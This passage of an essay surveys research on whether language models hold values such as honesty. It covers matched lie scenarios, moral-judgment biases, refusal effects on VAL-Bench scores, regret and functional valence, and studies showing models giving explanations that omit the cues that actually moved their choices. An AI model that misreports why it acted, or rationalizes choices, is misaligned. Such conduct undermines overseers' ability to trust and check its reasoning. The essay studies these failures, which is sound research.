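5. The model learns that the report was wrong and the battery does last 40 minutes, and it judges the salesman again.

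The last question needs two versions. In one, the salesman knew that the report was wrong, so he told the truth and the model should withdraw its criticism. In the other, he trusted the report, so he tried to deceive the customer and said something true by accident. A model that cares about honesty should still fault him there, though it may add that the customer was not harmed. A model that cares only about accurate statements would stop criticizing him in both versions.

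Other changes to the story should also affect some responses and not others:

| Change to the story | What should change | What should stay about the same |
|---|---|---|
| The customer needs the figure for her work | Blame for the salesman and for the model's own lie; the model's reluctance to say 40 | The model's estimate of the battery life |
| Honesty costs the saleswoman more | Praise for her | Blame for the salesman |
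| The salesman misread the report and believed what he said | Blame for deceiving the customer | The judgment that his figure was false |
| The salesman's message is longer or contains a spelling mistake | The model's rating of his writing | Every moral verdict |

A model could learn to condemn the salesman by imitation, so it is more informative to compare which lies it excuses and which it condemns. The comparison could use five lies, roughly in order of increasing seriousness: lies about a surprise party, an unwelcome gift, a colleague's job reference, the battery and a drug's side effects. Suppose the model tells the first two but not the other three. If one concern guides both its choices and its judgments, it should excuse people who tell the first two and fault people who tell the rest.

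Imitation could also produce this match if the model draws the line where most people do, so the best test cases are those where it draws the line somewhere unusual. Suppose it won't lie even about a surprise party but sees nothing wrong with other people doing so. It may be following a rule about its own output that is unrelated to its opinion of lying. Or it may hold itself to a stricter standard, as some people do, in which case it should judge its own lie more harshly than anyone else's.

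The model's judgment of its own lie is the hardest to collect. Researchers could insert a false message they wrote into the conversation as if the model had sent it, but the model may then condemn it just as it would anyone else's. It would be better to use a lie the model actually told, for instance because the shop's owner had instructed it to promote the product.

### Keeping the wording from deciding the verdict

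Comparing the model's own lie with the salesman's usually means comparing "you told the customer" with "he told the customer," and the change of pronoun can itself affect the model's judgment. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, tested six model families and found that they judged third-person sentences "fair" more often and penalized second-person sentences.

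We can correct for this by adding honest statements in both forms. Suppose the model scores the salesman's lie 7 out of 10 for blame and his honest statement 1, and scores its own lie 8 and its own honest statement 2. The gap between lie and honest statement is 6 in both cases, so the extra point for its own lie probably comes from the word "you" rather than from a harsher standard for itself.

Some verdicts also take more rewordings to test than others. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reworded and reframed stories about conflicts, then recorded how often the models changed their verdict on who was at fault. Verdicts that blamed someone other than the narrator changed 8.9 percent of the time, while verdicts that blamed nobody changed 54 percent of the time. A single wording may therefore be enough to learn that a model blames a lying salesman, but not to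 learn whether it excuses one who made an honest mistake.

The emotional tone of the stories should also stay constant. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) induced emotions in seven models and found that positive emotions made the models rate actions as more acceptable, while negative emotions made them rate actions as less acceptable. The effect reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no judgments and was weaker in more capable models.

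To check for irrelevant influences, researchers can ask for a second rating that should not vary with the moral one. *Value Entanglement* (2026) has models rate the morality of actions and the grammaticality of sentences, both from −10 to 10. If a spelling mistake in the salesman's message lowers his moral score, the model is responding to more than the lie.

It also helps to ask about the lie and its consequences separately. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked models and people whether patients were responsible for a harmful behavior, and then whether they were responsible for disease and deprivation. The models matched people on the behavior, but those that did not reason before answering assigned noticeably less responsibility for the disease and deprivation. If we asked only whether the salesman was responsible for the customer's wasted money, such a model might appear not to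 mind his lie.

### Consistency across related questions

Existing studies test parts of such a set, mostly with general questions about values. For *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024) gave models about 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared each model's answers across paraphrases, related questions on one topic, multiple-choice and open-ended formats, and four languages.

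The models, which were large for the time, were about as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. On a scale where 0 is perfect consistency, average inconsistency within a topic was 0.29 for people, 0.19 for Llama 3 and 0.12 for the base version of Llama 3, which had not been fine-tuned. Llama 3 was much less consistent about euthanasia than about women's rights.

Moore and colleagues assume that consistency is necessary for having a value, but it isn't sufficient. Their measure compares the probabilities that a model gives to each answer, so a model that gave support and opposition equal probability on every question would be perfectly consistent without having a view on anything.

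*Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2025) tested whether different values go together in a model as they do in people, which is closer to a test of integration. The study used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 values in a circle. Neighboring values, such as independence and the pursuit of novelty, tend to go together, and both of these conflict with conformity, which is on the other side. Six models answered a 57-item questionnaire 300 times under each of five prompts, and the researchers compared the correlations between values with those in data from 53,472 people.

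With only the standard instructions, the models' correlations did not resemble those of humans. The researchers then told the models to answer as a person who emphasizes one particular value, such as obeying all rules and laws. The models scored that value highest, its neighbors on the circle nearly as high, and more distant values lower. A measure of mismatch with the human pattern fell from 0.92 to 0.23 for GPT-4 and from 0.61 to 0.10 for Llama 3.1 70B.

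Under the standard instructions, a model's answers barely varied from one run to the next. We can't find correlations without variation, so the poor result doesn't show that the model's values are unconnected. We would have the same problem with a person who filled in the same questionnaire 300 times in one afternoon. In the better result, the models were playing a different person each time. This shows that they have learned which values go together in people, but they could use this knowledge without having any of the values themselves, as a novelist can when writing a character.

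Even this knowledge depends on the prompt. When Moore and colleagues tried to shift models' answers by adding the name of one of Schwartz's values, the names of unrelated values had more influence than those of relevant ones. Asking a model to answer as a certain kind of person may work better than naming a value, though the two studies also used different models.

### Stability and stated confidence

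We might expect a model that holds a view firmly to give stable answers and state high confidence in them. Du, Sun and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Investigating Value-Reasoning Reliability in Small Large Language Models* by putting each question ten times to four models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A model's consistency in one test format is a poor guide to its consistency in another. Mistral-7B always gave the same answers about how closely it resembled the people in a values questionnaire, but when it wrote freely about the same items, it kept a consistent stance on only 10 percent of them. GLM4-9B changed its answer at least once on every questionnaire item, but on none of the 1,613 two-option scenarios. Du and colleagues suspect that this is partly because the questionnaire offers six options.

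Stated confidence was a poor guide to how consistently the models answered, with correlations ranging from −0.36 to 0.30. Llama-3-8B also favored the second option strongly enough to interfere with its apparent values. When the researchers shuffled the options, only 52 percent of its choices between values and 45 percent of its choices between actions still matched the originals.

These models are small, and larger ones may do better.

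### VAL-Bench and the effect of refusals

*VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests whether a model keeps its view when a prompt pushes it toward the opposite one. It uses 114,745 pairs of prompts built from Wikipedia sections on controversies. In one pair, the first prompt asks the model to explain why it believes sweatshops harm workers, and the second asks why it believes they are a necessary part of economic development. The model sees the prompts separately. If it has a stable view, it should accept one claim and resist the other.

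Another language model scores each pair of responses from −2 for complete disagreement to 2 for complete agreement. The average, converted to a scale from 0 to 100, is the tested model's consistency score. If the tested model refuses both prompts, the pair counts as complete agreement. If it refuses only one, the pair gets the midpoint.

A model that refused everything would therefore score 100 without expressing any view. A model that refused both sides of 30 percent of the pairs and contradicted itself on all the others would score 30.

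We can work out how much refusals contribute to the published scores. Let r2 be the percentage of pairs in which a model refuses both prompts and r1 the percentage in which it refuses one. Then:

points from refusals = r2 + r1/2

average on answered pairs = 100 × (score − points from refusals)/(100 − r1 − r2)

| Model | Score | Refused both (%) | Refused one (%) | Points from refusals | Average on answered pairs |
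|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 68.8 | 15.1 | 30.4 | 30.3 | 70.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 68.3 | 2.4 | 8.7 | 6.7 | 69.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 42.9 | 0.3 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 42.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.4 | 1.0 | 12.4 | 7.2 | 22.2 |
| GPT-5 Chat | 19.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 19.4 |

Under Gupta and colleagues' scoring rule, refusals explain very little of the gap between the Claude models and GPT-5 Chat, although the paper says they drive much of the variation between models. Claude Haiku 3.5 got 30 points from refusals, but it averaged slightly more on the pairs it answered than overall, because refusing one side earns only half marks. Refusals did raise the score of Llama 4 Scout, which was much less consistent when it answered.

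This calculation can't show how a model would have answered the prompts it refused. Claude Haiku 3.5 might have refused exactly the pairs on which it would have contradicted itself. The scoring model also misses some refusals. When Gupta and colleagues gave it a set of only refusals, it recognized about 85 percent.

Answers in which a model says it lacks information cause a similar problem, since they don't count as refusals. Claude Sonnet 4 gave such answers to both prompts in 15 percent of pairs. If all of these pairs scored as complete agreement and none overlapped with the refusals, its average on the remaining pairs would be about 63, which is lower than 69 but still far above GPT-5 Chat's.

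A refusal can also express a value. A model that condemns sweatshops when given one prompt and declines to defend them when given the other has a fairly clear position, but VAL-Bench scores it only at the midpoint.

Low scores are ambiguous too, because a model prompted to explain why it believes something may treat the prompt as a request for a persuasive essay. A debate coach can write good speeches for both sides and still have an opinion. To check whether a model is doing the same, researchers could ask it directly, in a separate conversation, what it thinks of sweatshops, and see whether its answer predicts how it judges a company that uses them.

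### Principles, cases and praise

A model's general principles and its verdicts on cases may both be stable without being connected. *Virtue Semantics* tested for this connection in Llama-3, Gemini and GPT-4. It used several methods to estimate how much importance each model gives to various virtues, then tested whether the estimates predicted the model's choices in dilemmas where virtues conflict. Every model's estimates differed somewhat between methods, and even the most consistent model's estimates did not closely match its choices.

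*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites a similar finding by Nunes and colleagues (2024), who call the gap between abstract principles and concrete judgments "moral hypocrisy." That name is too harsh for some of these gaps. Someone who thinks honesty generally matters more than kindness can still approve of a trivial lie that spares a friend great pain. A ranking of virtues gives their order but not their relative weights, so it can't settle most dilemmas. Some models may not even have a consistent ranking, judging by *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which tested whether choices between seven moral principles are transitive.

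A fairer test would ask the model a question of principle whose answer settles the case, such as whether a seller may overstate a product's performance to make a sale. It would present the salesman's case in a separate conversation, so that the model can't just repeat its answer. It also matters whether the model or the researcher supplies the categories. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) first has models describe their ethical reasoning in their own terms, then asks them to place themselves within three established frameworks, and also gives them five dilemmas. This order lets researchers see whether a model mentions honesty before anyone asks about it.

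*What does AI consider praiseworthy?* (2024) tested praise more directly. It gave six models statements in which users announced what they were going to do, such as harming animals, and scored each reply from −2 for strong criticism to 2 for strong praise. Across 2,016 items, GPT-3.5 Turbo's praise scores correlated at 0.85 with human ratings of the actions. An advantage of this design is that the models volunteer praise or criticism without being asked for a moral verdict. But imitation could explain the agreement with human ratings here too.

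None of these studies compares a model's own honest and dishonest choices with its praise and blame for the same conduct. The matched set for honesty is so far only a proposal, but researchers could build most of it with methods from these studies.

### Why an apology is weak evidence of regret

When a person regrets a lie, she believes she did wrong, feels bad about it, wishes she had told the truth and is usually more careful next time. The feeling matters because, on Scheffler's account and many others, valuing something includes being susceptible to emotions about it.

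Models apologize readily, but they may be responding to the accusation rather than the lie. To find out which, we can accuse the model of lying after some of its true statements as well as after its lies. If it apologizes just as often in both cases, the apology doesn't depend on whether it lied. We should also let it discover some of its lies without an accusation, for example by showing it the test report again. If it apologizes only when someone complains, it is probably trying to placate the customer.

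*The Compositional Architecture of Regret in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a model fake evidence, then a hint, then the real evidence, and searches for neurons associated with any regret the model expresses. The paper acknowledges that this method covers only overt expressions of regret. Another difficulty is that a model misled by fake evidence has made a mistake rather than lied. A witness who unknowingly relied on a forged document may be sorry about the result, but she has no reason to feel guilty of dishonesty.

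A model's internal states could show that it registers a mistake before anyone points it out. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes small models trained only on correct solutions to math problems. Sometimes such a model begins to define a quantity that it can't yet calculate. In about 60 percent of these cases, researchers could tell from its internal states, immediately after it named the quantity, that the step was impossible. The paper calls this pattern "regretful", but "error detection" is more accurate, since people can notice a slip in their arithmetic without minding it. Still, regret requires something like error detection first, and an apology doesn't show that the model detected its error.

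### What the evidence on functional valence shows

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of a mental state. A state has functional valence if it plays the same causal role as a pleasant or unpleasant state, whether or not anyone consciously feels it. In *Do bots feel bad?*, Williams (2026) reviews three studies in which researchers claim to have found such states in language models.

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to 171 emotion concepts. The main dimension along which these patterns differ correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how positive each emotion is. Ren and colleagues asked 56 models which of two conversations had made them happier, and found that the answers were fairly coherent. Han, Chalmers and Izmailov trained a small model on a maze with good and bad squares. They found an internal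 axis that distinguished good outcomes from bad ones in the maze, and also right answers from wrong ones in unrelated tasks.

Williams accepts that these states meet some minimal conditions for valence. They can be positive or negative, they vary in strength, they come and go, and they respond systematically to what happens in the text. But a belief about someone's emotions could meet all of these conditions too, as could a preference. Williams therefore looks for four more distinctive features, and concludes that the evidence doesn't establish any of them:

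- Unpleasant states motivate us to get away from their causes and also to relieve the states themselves, as when we take a painkiller. Ren and colleagues found that models were more likely to end conversations that they would rate as less happy, although much more so in some models than in others. The models might have been ending conversations that they judged inappropriate. None of the three studies tested whether a model acts to change its own internal state.
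- Many theorists think that valence provides a common scale for comparing very different options. The best evidence comes from a fourth study, by Gilg and colleagues, who made a model choose a task it would otherwise have rejected by adjusting one internal direction. The same method had no effect in a larger model.
- A person's pain is her own, which is different from believing that someone is in pain. Sofroniew and colleagues found that Claude uses the same patterns for the emotions of the assistant, the user and fictional characters.
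- Bad moods affect attention, memory and the interpretation of ambiguous events. None of the three studies tested for this. The shifts in moral judgment found by *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* look similar, but they may only reflect the associations of emotional material.

The third feature matters most for regret. We can disapprove of anyone's lie but feel guilty only about our own. If the same internal pattern appears when a model reads about the salesman's lie and when it rereads its own, that pattern can't be what makes regret different from disapproval. As Williams notes, the difference might still lie elsewhere, such as in what the rest of the model does with the pattern. The matched set includes the same lie told by the model and by someone else, so researchers could compare the model's internal states and later behavior in the two cases.

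Williams considers it an entirely open question whether models have functional valence. Zare (2026), in *Functional Emotion Without Character*, is more doubtful that models have emotions of the kind that could belong to a character with lasting values. Zare agrees that the emotion patterns in Claude affect its behavior, since adjusting them changes how often the model resorts to blackmail or flattery. But Zare argues that character also requires continuity over time, a model of itself that ties the system's history to its values, and a body or something similar that gives the system a stake in what happens.

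Regret plausibly requires continuity, because a model with no record of a lie cannot regret telling it. The claim that regret also requires a body is easier to dispute, because regret about a lie doesn't seem to depend on hunger or injury. A functionalist will ask what a body contributes that other ways of having something at stake could not.

### Regret as a change in what the model does next

A functionalist can reply that much of regret's role is to change how a person judges and acts afterward. Someone who regrets a lie corrects it, gives honesty more weight the next time she is tempted to lie, and may become slower to trust her own excuses. If a model's lie leads to the same changes in its judgments and choices, those changes fill part of regret's role, even if we never settle whether the model has functional valence.

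To test this, we would let the model discover from the report that it told a customer the battery lasted 40 minutes when it knew the battery lasted 20. We would then see whether it corrects the figure without being asked. A little later, another customer would ask about something else, such as a delivery date, where a false answer would again help the sale. The model should now be more likely to tell the truth than if it had not lied earlier.

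Three comparisons would help rule out simpler explanations. If the model becomes equally careful after reading about the salesman's lie, it may only be reacting to the topic of honesty. If it becomes equally careful after an innocent mistake about the battery, the change concerns accuracy rather than deceit. If it becomes careful only when the customer is angry, its care probably serves to avoid complaints.

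Williams proposes an experiment that could connect such changes to an internal state. A model explores Han and colleagues' maze without training or verbal feedback. After each move, researchers push the model's internal activity toward the good or bad end of the axis, depending on the square. If the axis works as a reward signal, the model should learn to avoid the bad squares and keep avoiding them for a while after the researchers stop. In an honesty version, researchers would push the activity toward the bad end after lies, then check whether the model lies less in new situations without the push. A positive result would show that the state can teach the model to avoid lying, but not that lying normally produces the state. To show that, researchers would have to find the state arising after the model lies, without their intervention.

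People who think valuing requires conscious feeling will say that all this leaves out the most important part of regret, and they would say the same about a model that passed every test of functional valence. On the layer account, though, a lack of emotion doesn't rule out valuing even in people, since Barak may still value his partnership when he is too depressed to feel much about it.

The more practical limitation is that many models start each conversation with no record of earlier ones. Any change that follows a lie will therefore end with the conversation unless someone saves the transcript and shows it to the model again, or uses it in further training.

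## Testing whether explanations name what moved the choice

If a value led a model to choose one answer over another, the model's explanation should usually mention what it valued. To test this, we change one feature of the question, then check whether the choice changes and whether the explanation mentions that feature.

### Four possible results

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) defines a faithful explanation in these terms: it mentions the feature if changing it altered the decision, and leaves it out otherwise. There are four possible results:

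| Did changing the feature change the choice? | Did the explanation cite the feature? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The model drops an answer once we add a false claim to it, and cites accuracy |
| Yes | No | The model picks whichever answer comes second, and cites clarity |
| No | Yes | The model praises the extra detail in the longer answer, but still picks that answer after we cut the detail |
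| No | No | The model ignores the font and never mentions it |

Favoring honest answers belongs in the first row if accuracy decides the choice. Position bias usually belongs in the second. Length is harder to place, because a model that picks a padded answer may call it "thorough," which may or may not count as mentioning length. To test this, we can pair the padded answer with a shorter one that contains more information. If the model still picks the padded answer and calls it thorough, thoroughness wasn't the reason for the choice.

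Reversing the order can reveal an influence that the explanation left out, but it can't show whether the reason the model gave had any effect. To test that, we also have to change the quality the model cited. If a model says it chose an answer because it was accurate, we add errors to that answer, starting with a small one, and see when the model stops choosing it.

Models can also propose the changes themselves. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tests whether a model's own edits to a text change its answer. Larger models succeeded more often, with a correlation of 0.87 between size and success, so they can apparently identify part of what their answers depend on. But a model that can't identify position as an influence is unlikely to propose swapping the order of the answers.

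### From "always A" to reasoning models

In the best-known experiment of this kind, Turpin and colleagues (2023) showed models several solved multiple-choice questions before asking a new one, and arranged the options so that the correct answer to every solved question was A. The models' answers shifted toward A, but their written reasoning gave other reasons for choosing it. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes the wider result that, on a set of hard reasoning tasks, the models were systematically influenced by features their explanations never mentioned.

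Following the pattern may be reasonable. A student who noticed that every answer so far was A might guess A again, and she could explain why if asked. Her preference for A would be connected to a belief about the test. The models' explanations gave no sign of such a belief.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, ran similar tests on reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems at length before answering. In one test, a black square marked the correct answer in the solved examples and a possibly wrong answer in the new question. When the square changed their answer, the three reasoning models described its influence 17, 25 and 35 percent of the time. The best non-reasoning model did so 3 percent of the time.

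In another test, models were told that a Stanford professor favored a certain answer. DeepSeek-R1 described the professor's influence in 59 percent of the cases where it switched to that answer, compared with 7 percent for its non-reasoning counterpart. When a user instead replied, "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost no model gave this as the reason it changed its answer.

Models also changed 1 to 5 percent of their answers without any such cue. Some of the switches that Chua and Evans counted may therefore have happened by chance, and an explanation that left out the professor would then have been correct. But the cues changed 10 to 30 percent of the reasoning models' answers, so chance can't account for most of the omissions.

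Training might explain some of this silence. Chua and Evans asked GPT-4o to rate responses as a reward model would, and it preferred those that hid the cue's influence. If developers reward models in this way, a model could learn to leave out an influence it would otherwise have mentioned. Malmgren raised this problem about blocked effects, and it makes silence weaker evidence of isolation.

Young tested twelve reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. They most often acknowledged a hint presented as coming from a stolen answer key (79.4 percent), and least often one presented as their own earlier answer (35.5 percent). Model size made little difference to how often they acknowledged hints.

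These rates depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgment. For the professor hint, the rate was 53.9 percent under Young's main judge, which assessed whether the answer depended on the hint. It was 97.3 percent under a second method, which began by accepting any response containing a phrase such as "professor believes." So the models often mentioned the professor without presenting his opinion as a reason. The wording of the hints may matter too. Young's overall figure for DeepSeek-R1 was 74.8 percent, while Chen and colleagues had earlier found 39 percent with less explicit hints.

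The result of such a test also depends on where we look for the explanation. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a hint had influenced a reasoning model. In 55.4 percent of them, the model acknowledged the hint in the reasoning it wrote before answering but not in the final answer. In 11.8 percent it acknowledged the hint in neither, and in almost all the rest it did so in both. Someone who read only the final answers would therefore think the hint was far less connected to the models' reasoning than it was.

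We can't learn much about position from this. One of Young's hints only moved a wrong answer to position A, without solved examples to suggest a pattern. Only 186 of 5,976 answers, about 3 percent, switched to that wrong answer, and chance might explain most of those switches. Young left these cases out of the acknowledgment rates.

### Influences that nobody planted

Researchers inserted the hints in these experiments, so models might be more open about influences that arise in ordinary use. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for such influences in hiring, loan and university admission decisions. One language model suggested features that might matter and wrote two versions of each application that differed in one feature. Seven other models then made the decisions. The researchers reported a feature as an unmentioned bias if it shifted decisions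 significantly in one direction and the model cited it in at most 30 percent of the cases where the decision changed.

Claude Sonnet 4 approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often for applicants from minority religions. In one case, two applications differed only in a sentence about religion. Claude rejected one, citing the applicant's debt relative to income, and approved the other on the stated grounds that good credit outweighed the same debt. When its decision changed between two versions of an application, it cited religion only 12.4 percent of the time.

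An effect of 3.7 points means that religion made no difference to most decisions, so Claude was usually right not to mention it in its loan explanations. Some decisions probably also changed by chance, because Claude judged each version only once. Even so, the debt cannot explain why Claude treated two applicants with identical finances differently.

Grok 4.1 Fast had fewer unmentioned biases, partly because it discussed applicants' backgrounds much more often. But sometimes it mentioned them only to dismiss them as "irrelevant to financial underwriting," and the researchers counted this as citing the feature. A feature the model dismisses can still influence its decision, so mentioning backgrounds more often doesn't guarantee accurate explanations.

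The method can miss biases as well. When the researchers told a model to secretly favor certain applicants, they detected the bias in 85 percent of cases. They also discarded 42 percent of the suggested features because the two versions seemed to differ in more than one way.

Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, found contradictory explanations by reversing questions. Asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always answered no, reasoning that India is in the Northern Hemisphere. Asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it answered no 63 percent of the time. In one of these answers, its explanation was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places so far apart.

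Across 4,834 pairs of questions, the share showing such a pattern ranged from 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning to 13.49 percent for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suspect that the model starts with a bias toward "yes" or "no" and then finds an argument for that answer. They could partly detect the bias in the models' internal states before the reasoning began. They acknowledge that different wording might instead lead the model to recall different facts. The model would then be sincerely reporting the facts it used, but not the wording that led it to recall them.

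### Rationalization in models used as judges

Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025), in *The Silent Judge*, asked two models to pick the better of two answers and briefly say why. The researchers labeled one answer as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels. On general-knowledge questions, GPT-4o chose the first answer 72 percent of the time when it was labeled 2025 and 42 percent when it was labeled 1950. The explanations never mentioned the labels and instead cited qualities such as clarity, fluency or completeness.

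An answer labelled 1950 could well be out of date, so a judge could have defended using the label. That makes it more surprising that the explanations didn't mention it. But the prompt required the choice before the reason, so the written reason couldn't have influenced the choice.

Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, offer a more systematic framework. They hold two summaries fixed and change only what the judge is told about them, in five conditions:

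- **Blind:** the summaries have no labels.
- **Truth:** one label attributes a summary to a language model, and the other to a traditional summarizer.
- **Flip:** the two labels trade places.
- **Placebo:** the labels look credible but carry no information.
- **Reveal-After:** the judge decides with the Flip labels, then sees the Truth labels and can revise its verdict.

A judge is "cue-invariant" if the labels affect neither its verdict r nor its explanation e. With X for the texts, C for the labels and φ for any measurable property of the explanation:

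Pr(r | X, C) = Pr(r | X)

E[φ(e) | X, C] = E[φ(e) | X]

The first equation means that the labels don't change the probability of any verdict. The second means that they don't change the explanation on average, for instance in how often it praises detail.

Cue invariance is a reasonable standard for a good judge, but it doesn't measure whether an explanation is honest. A judge that chose a summary for its label and said so would break the second equation, because its explanation would change with the label, while a judge that followed the label but always praised accuracy could satisfy it. To assess integration, we also need to know whether the explanation mentions the label, which Marioriyad and colleagues measured.

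Tapwal and colleagues tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Most of their experiments compared two paraphrases written by the same model, so neither was much better than the other. Two people compared 100 of these pairs, and one judged 94 to be ties and the other 92. But the models never declared a tie when they gave a direct verdict and then explained it.

Gemma-2-9B preferred summary 1 in 540 of 1,000 pairs without labels, in all 1,000 with the Truth labels, and in 800 with the reversed (Flip) labels. If it had been favoring the source named in the labels, reversing them should have brought the number below 540. The labels clearly affected its verdicts, but apparently not because it favored one source over the other.

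The framework also measures how much an explanation changes when the verdict stays the same. It represents each explanation as a vector and calculates (1 − cosine)/2, where cosine is the similarity between two vectors. Identical explanations score 0 and unrelated ones should score about 0.5. The scores reported for the label conditions, 0.75 to 0.81, are hard to believe, because they would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries were less alike than unrelated texts.

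The results for length are more plausible. Tapwal and colleagues padded one summary with redundant text and compared direct verdicts with two other methods. In the first, the judge considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding. In the second, called Proof-Before-Preference, it wrote notes with supporting quotations, then had to base its scores on those notes without editing them.

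| Method | Shift of verdicts toward the padded summary | Explanations that echoed the padding |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict | 4–11 points | 30–55% |
| Criteria first | 9–14 points | 48–70% |
| Proof-Before-Preference | 0–2 points | 15–26% |

An explanation counted as echoing the padding if, for example, it praised the padded summary's "detail." There were many more such explanations than changed verdicts, so the judges often seem to have cited detail that didn't affect their verdicts. Some judges might have praised detail even without the padding, though.

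The judges were more susceptible to padding when they considered the criteria first, so writing reasons before a verdict doesn't ensure that the reasons determine it. Proof-Before-Preference did much better, partly because it called most pairs ties. That was correct for these summaries, but it doesn't show how well the method would explain a choice between answers of clearly different quality. Tapwal and colleagues tested only summaries, and they report no confidence intervals or repeated runs with different random seeds.

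### How a position-driven choice can look integrated

Suppose a shop's model has to choose between two replies to a customer. The first says that the vacuum cleaner's battery will last as long as she needs, and the second says that it runs for 20 minutes. The model picks the second and explains that the customer deserves the truth. This explanation fits with the model's disapproval of the salesman who lied about the battery, so the choice seems to come from a concern for honesty.

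Now we swap the replies. The model picks the reassuring one, which is now second, and explains that this reply is kinder to a worried customer. Each explanation expresses a familiar value and may fit the model's other opinions, but position determined both choices. The model's views about honesty and kindness may be well integrated with each other, while its disposition to pick the second reply is connected to neither.

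The main danger in relying on explanations is that language models have read many good reasons for choosing one thing over another, so they can usually find one for whichever answer they happened to pick. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) describes an experiment in which random sampling settled a model's choice, which was then left in the conversation. The model's stated preference afterward matched the choice about 99 percent of the time, and its explanations supported that choice.

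Researchers should therefore collect explanations with the replies in both orders before interpreting either explanation. If the model picks whichever reply comes second and says both times that its choice is more accurate, at least one of the explanations is false. Such cases are common enough to matter, since even the stronger judges in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) changed about 12 to 15 percent of their verdicts when the order changed.

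A choice can also have more than one cause. If a model narrows the choice to two good replies by accuracy and then picks between them by position, its explanation is partly true when it cites only accuracy. We could see accuracy's influence if adding an error to one of the two replies reliably made the model reject it in both positions.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) suggests a way to measure how much an explanation tells us. A second model predicts how the first will answer altered questions, once with its explanation and once without:

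simulatability gain = accuracy with explanation − accuracy without explanation

Suppose a model chooses by content on 70 of 100 pairs of answers and picks whichever answer comes second on the other 30. We show the predictor the model's choice in one order and ask what the model will choose when the order is reversed. Without explanations, the predictor assumes the model will keep the same answer and is right 70 times. If the explanations always cite accuracy, the predictor has no reason to change its predictions, so the gain is zero. If the explanations for the other 30 pairs instead cited position, the predictor could get all 100 right, a gain of 30 points.

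Developers can train models to give more informative explanations. In one example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model had followed the user's opinion without mentioning it, and after training it said that it was deferring to the user. The model's self-description now matches its disposition to defer, but we would still need to know whether it thinks deference is a good reason to change an answer.

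### People also invent reasons

People fail this test too, so it may seem unfair to apply it to models. Nisbett and Wilson showed people four identical pairs of stockings, and they preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one. None mentioned position, and they described differences that didn't exist. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) recounts this experiment and later work on choice blindness, in which researchers secretly replace what someone chose and ask her to explain the choice. In Johansson and colleagues' study of faces, people noticed only 13 percent of the replacements at the time, and often gave detailed reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. In a study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the replacements.

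Wu repeated the experiment with 50 people who were comparing answers written by AI models. In 200 trials, the answer they had chosen was replaced with the other one, and they failed to notice 91 percent of the time. One person chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by reference to Venus, then praised the replacement as specific and accurate, although it wrongly said that Lucifer is a planet.

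Wu also told fifteen models that they had chosen the answer they had in fact rejected. Nine of them accepted this at most 1.5 percent of the time, and the other six between 4.1 and 33 percent. When the models' first response contained only a choice, without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 percent. Wu takes this as evidence that models detect the change by matching text, not by monitoring their choices. That conclusion is too broad, because only four models became significantly worse at detecting the change without the reasoning, and six still detected it almost every time.

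Nisbett and Wilson's experiment is the closer parallel to position bias, since nobody misled the shoppers about which pair they had picked. It also shows why a false explanation is weak evidence that someone lacks the value she cites. A shopper who praises the knit of the stockings may care a great deal about quality, but the pairs did not differ in quality, so something else determined her choice. If one pair had had a hole, she would probably have rejected that pair wherever it lay on the table.

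The objection is right that a model can invent a reason and still have values, but that doesn't make the invented reason better evidence of what caused the choice. An explanation from a person or a model mostly shows what the speaker considers a good reason. To learn whether that reason moved the choice, we have to change the factor it cites and see whether the choice changes.

We usually trust a friend's explanations more than these experiments might suggest, because we have years of evidence about how she behaves. If she says she told an awkward truth because honesty matters to her, we can remember other times when she told the truth even though it made things harder for her. We have no such history with a new model, but we can run the same choice hundreds of times with one detail changed.

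An invented reason can also affect later choices. Wu cites studies in which people's later choices of faces followed preferences that researchers had falsely attributed to them, and in which reversing people's political answers shifted how they intended to vote. A similar test could let a model explain a position-driven choice by citing accuracy, then give it new pairs of answers in the same conversation. If the model now followed accuracy more and position less than a model that had explained nothing, its explanation would have begun to guide its choices, despite being false when given.

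## Testing whether self-descriptions fit the model that gives them

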